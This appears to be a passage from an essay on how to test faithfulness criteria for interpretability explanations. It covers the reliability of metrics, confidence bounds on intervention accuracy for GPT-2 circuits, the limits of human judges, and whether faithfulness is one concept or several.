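Another way to test a criterion without knowing the right explanation is to check whether it behaves consistently. In 2023, Anna Hedström and colleagues introduced MetaQuantus, the reliability test they later applied to versions of weight randomisation. It checks both a metric's scores and its ranking of explanation methods, after minor changes and after disruptive ones, and averages the four results.

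This is more informative than asking whether metrics agree, as Tomsett and colleagues did, because two metrics can agree by sharing a fault. But a metric can also be consistent and wrong, since, as Shanklin and colleagues note, the reliability of a measurement doesn't establish that it measures the right thing. For example, if a metric rewarded saliency maps for following the outlines of objects, its scores might barely change after a little noise and change a lot after heavy damage, yet it would not measure what the network used.

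A low score may also come from testing too few cases. Suppose an explanation has to reach an IIA of 95 per cent, and it gets 92 per cent. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives several ways to decide whether a gap like this could be due to chance. The simplest applies when the researcher fixes the number of tests, n, in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is within

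√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the observed one. For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. After 100 tests, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the true IIA could be anywhere from 78 to 100 per cent, and the explanation may well be good enough. After 10,000 tests, the margin is 1.4 points and the explanation has clearly failed.

Researchers often watch the score during an experiment and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the score. The method also lets researchers focus on the interventions most likely to reveal a failure, then reweight the results so they still estimate the original average.

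Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentence about Mary and John. Each test ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored the circuit's normal activity and measured how much of the normal performance returned. The average for each circuit was between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent. After 2,000 tests, the simpler confidence interval had a margin of about 7 points, too wide to tell the circuits apart. A method that accounts for how much the scores vary reduced the margin to about half a point.

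It took only 110 tests to establish that even the three-head circuit had an average recovery of at least 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26 heads, so a circuit can have an excellent, precisely measured score and still omit most of the accepted explanation. Asiaee states that the method can't show that a metric captures the right notion of a mechanism.

More tests don't help if the difference comes from the choice of intervention. Asiaee also compressed a digit classifier by merging 512 internal units into 256, and compared it with the original while swapping values between two images. The two networks agreed 98.4 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 55.9 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. Sampling error is far too small to explain this gap, so the compressed network is a faithful substitute under mild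 interventions but not under severe ones.

### When people agree

Agreement among people can't replace these tests if the people are judging how convincing an explanation sounds. If radiologists marked what an explanation should highlight for the network that detects pneumonia from a watermark, they would mark the lungs. A criterion chosen because it agreed with them would probably reject the correct explanation, which highlights the watermark.

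Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-marked answers to evaluate faithfulness, partly because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also cite evidence that experts trust explanations too readily.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five expect a medical network to look at the lungs, they will make the same mistake, and their majority is no more reliable than one judge.

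Agreement among judges is better evidence when they have seen the system's design, or when they use an explanation to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. In the second case, the experiment provides the evidence, and the judges only have to agree on what the explanation predicts.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss hard-selection models, in which one module selects words from a text and a second module gives a verdict based only on those words. The first module might decide on the verdict itself and signal it by selecting the beginning of the text for one answer and the end for the other. The second module could then ignore what the words mean. Under the usual definition, the selected words are still a faithful explanation because the second module saw nothing else, but readers would naturally think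 that the meaning of the words mattered.

To see whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict each model's verdict from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, this network was right 69 per cent of the time for one type of model and 54 per cent for another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This shows that the highlights carried some information that readers wouldn't expect, but it doesn't prove that the models used the positions as a signal.

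"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" concludes that faithfulness is a "vague and incomplete" requirement, and that an explanation should also match what people will take it to mean. Human judgment therefore has a legitimate role in testing a criterion, because people can report what they take an explanation to claim. We still need evidence about the system to determine whether that claim is true.

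### One criterion or many

Someone could accept all this and still think there is one correct criterion, which the existing ones approximate badly. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, and physicists responded by improving the instruments and the theory, not by concluding that temperature depends on why we want to measure it. Similarly, a realist about mechanisms thinks a network runs a particular algorithm, and that a faithful explanation describes that algorithm.

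Better experiments resolve some disagreements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an OR system in which units A and B both copy the same input. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce its ordinary behaviour, but only {A, B} still matches the system when we force each unit off in turn.

The realist might hope that enough experiments would settle every case like this. But some disagreements remain when every measurement is exact, as in Shanklin and colleagues' example of three explanations that each win on a different criterion. They distinguish three possible sources of such disagreement:

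- People have rival ideas of what faithfulness is.
- They share one idea but leave part of it open, and fill the gap differently.
- They want to measure exactly the same thing but use imperfect methods.

The thermometers are an example of imperfect methods. Shanklin and colleagues think most disagreement about faithfulness comes from the gap. The eight criteria they analyse all test whether a claim about the model's behaviour is true, but the claims and the ranges of inputs differ. The form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves can then help justify a choice.

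This is convincing for the criteria Shanklin and colleagues consider, but their choice of criteria partly determines the result. The tests that fit their general formula all measure accuracy against the model's scores. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe a network's internal steps has a rival idea of faithfulness and would reject that standard. Shanklin and colleagues mention that such rival ideas are possible, and they limit their conclusion to explanations that score or select input features.

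Carnap's work on probability suggests a way to accept both points. He argued that people used "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event. Each needed its own exact definition, and a definition of one was not a failed definition of the other. The claims "this phrase was enough for the verdict" and "the network computes the verdict in these steps" may likewise need separate criteria, and each claim can still be true or false.

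*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But once researchers specify the questions an explanation should answer, the forms it may take and how to measure its errors, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. If several explanations are equally good, researchers should report all of them.

If an explanation's purpose determines the criterion, researchers can choose whichever purpose makes their explanation look best. By the paper's own account, its framework doesn't prevent this, and its only safeguard is a request that researchers report their choices. A stronger safeguard would be to state the claim, the interventions and the pass mark before scoring anything. Otherwise, a bank could see which reasons each criterion would put in its credit-denial notices, then pick the criterion that left out the most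 embarrassing reason.
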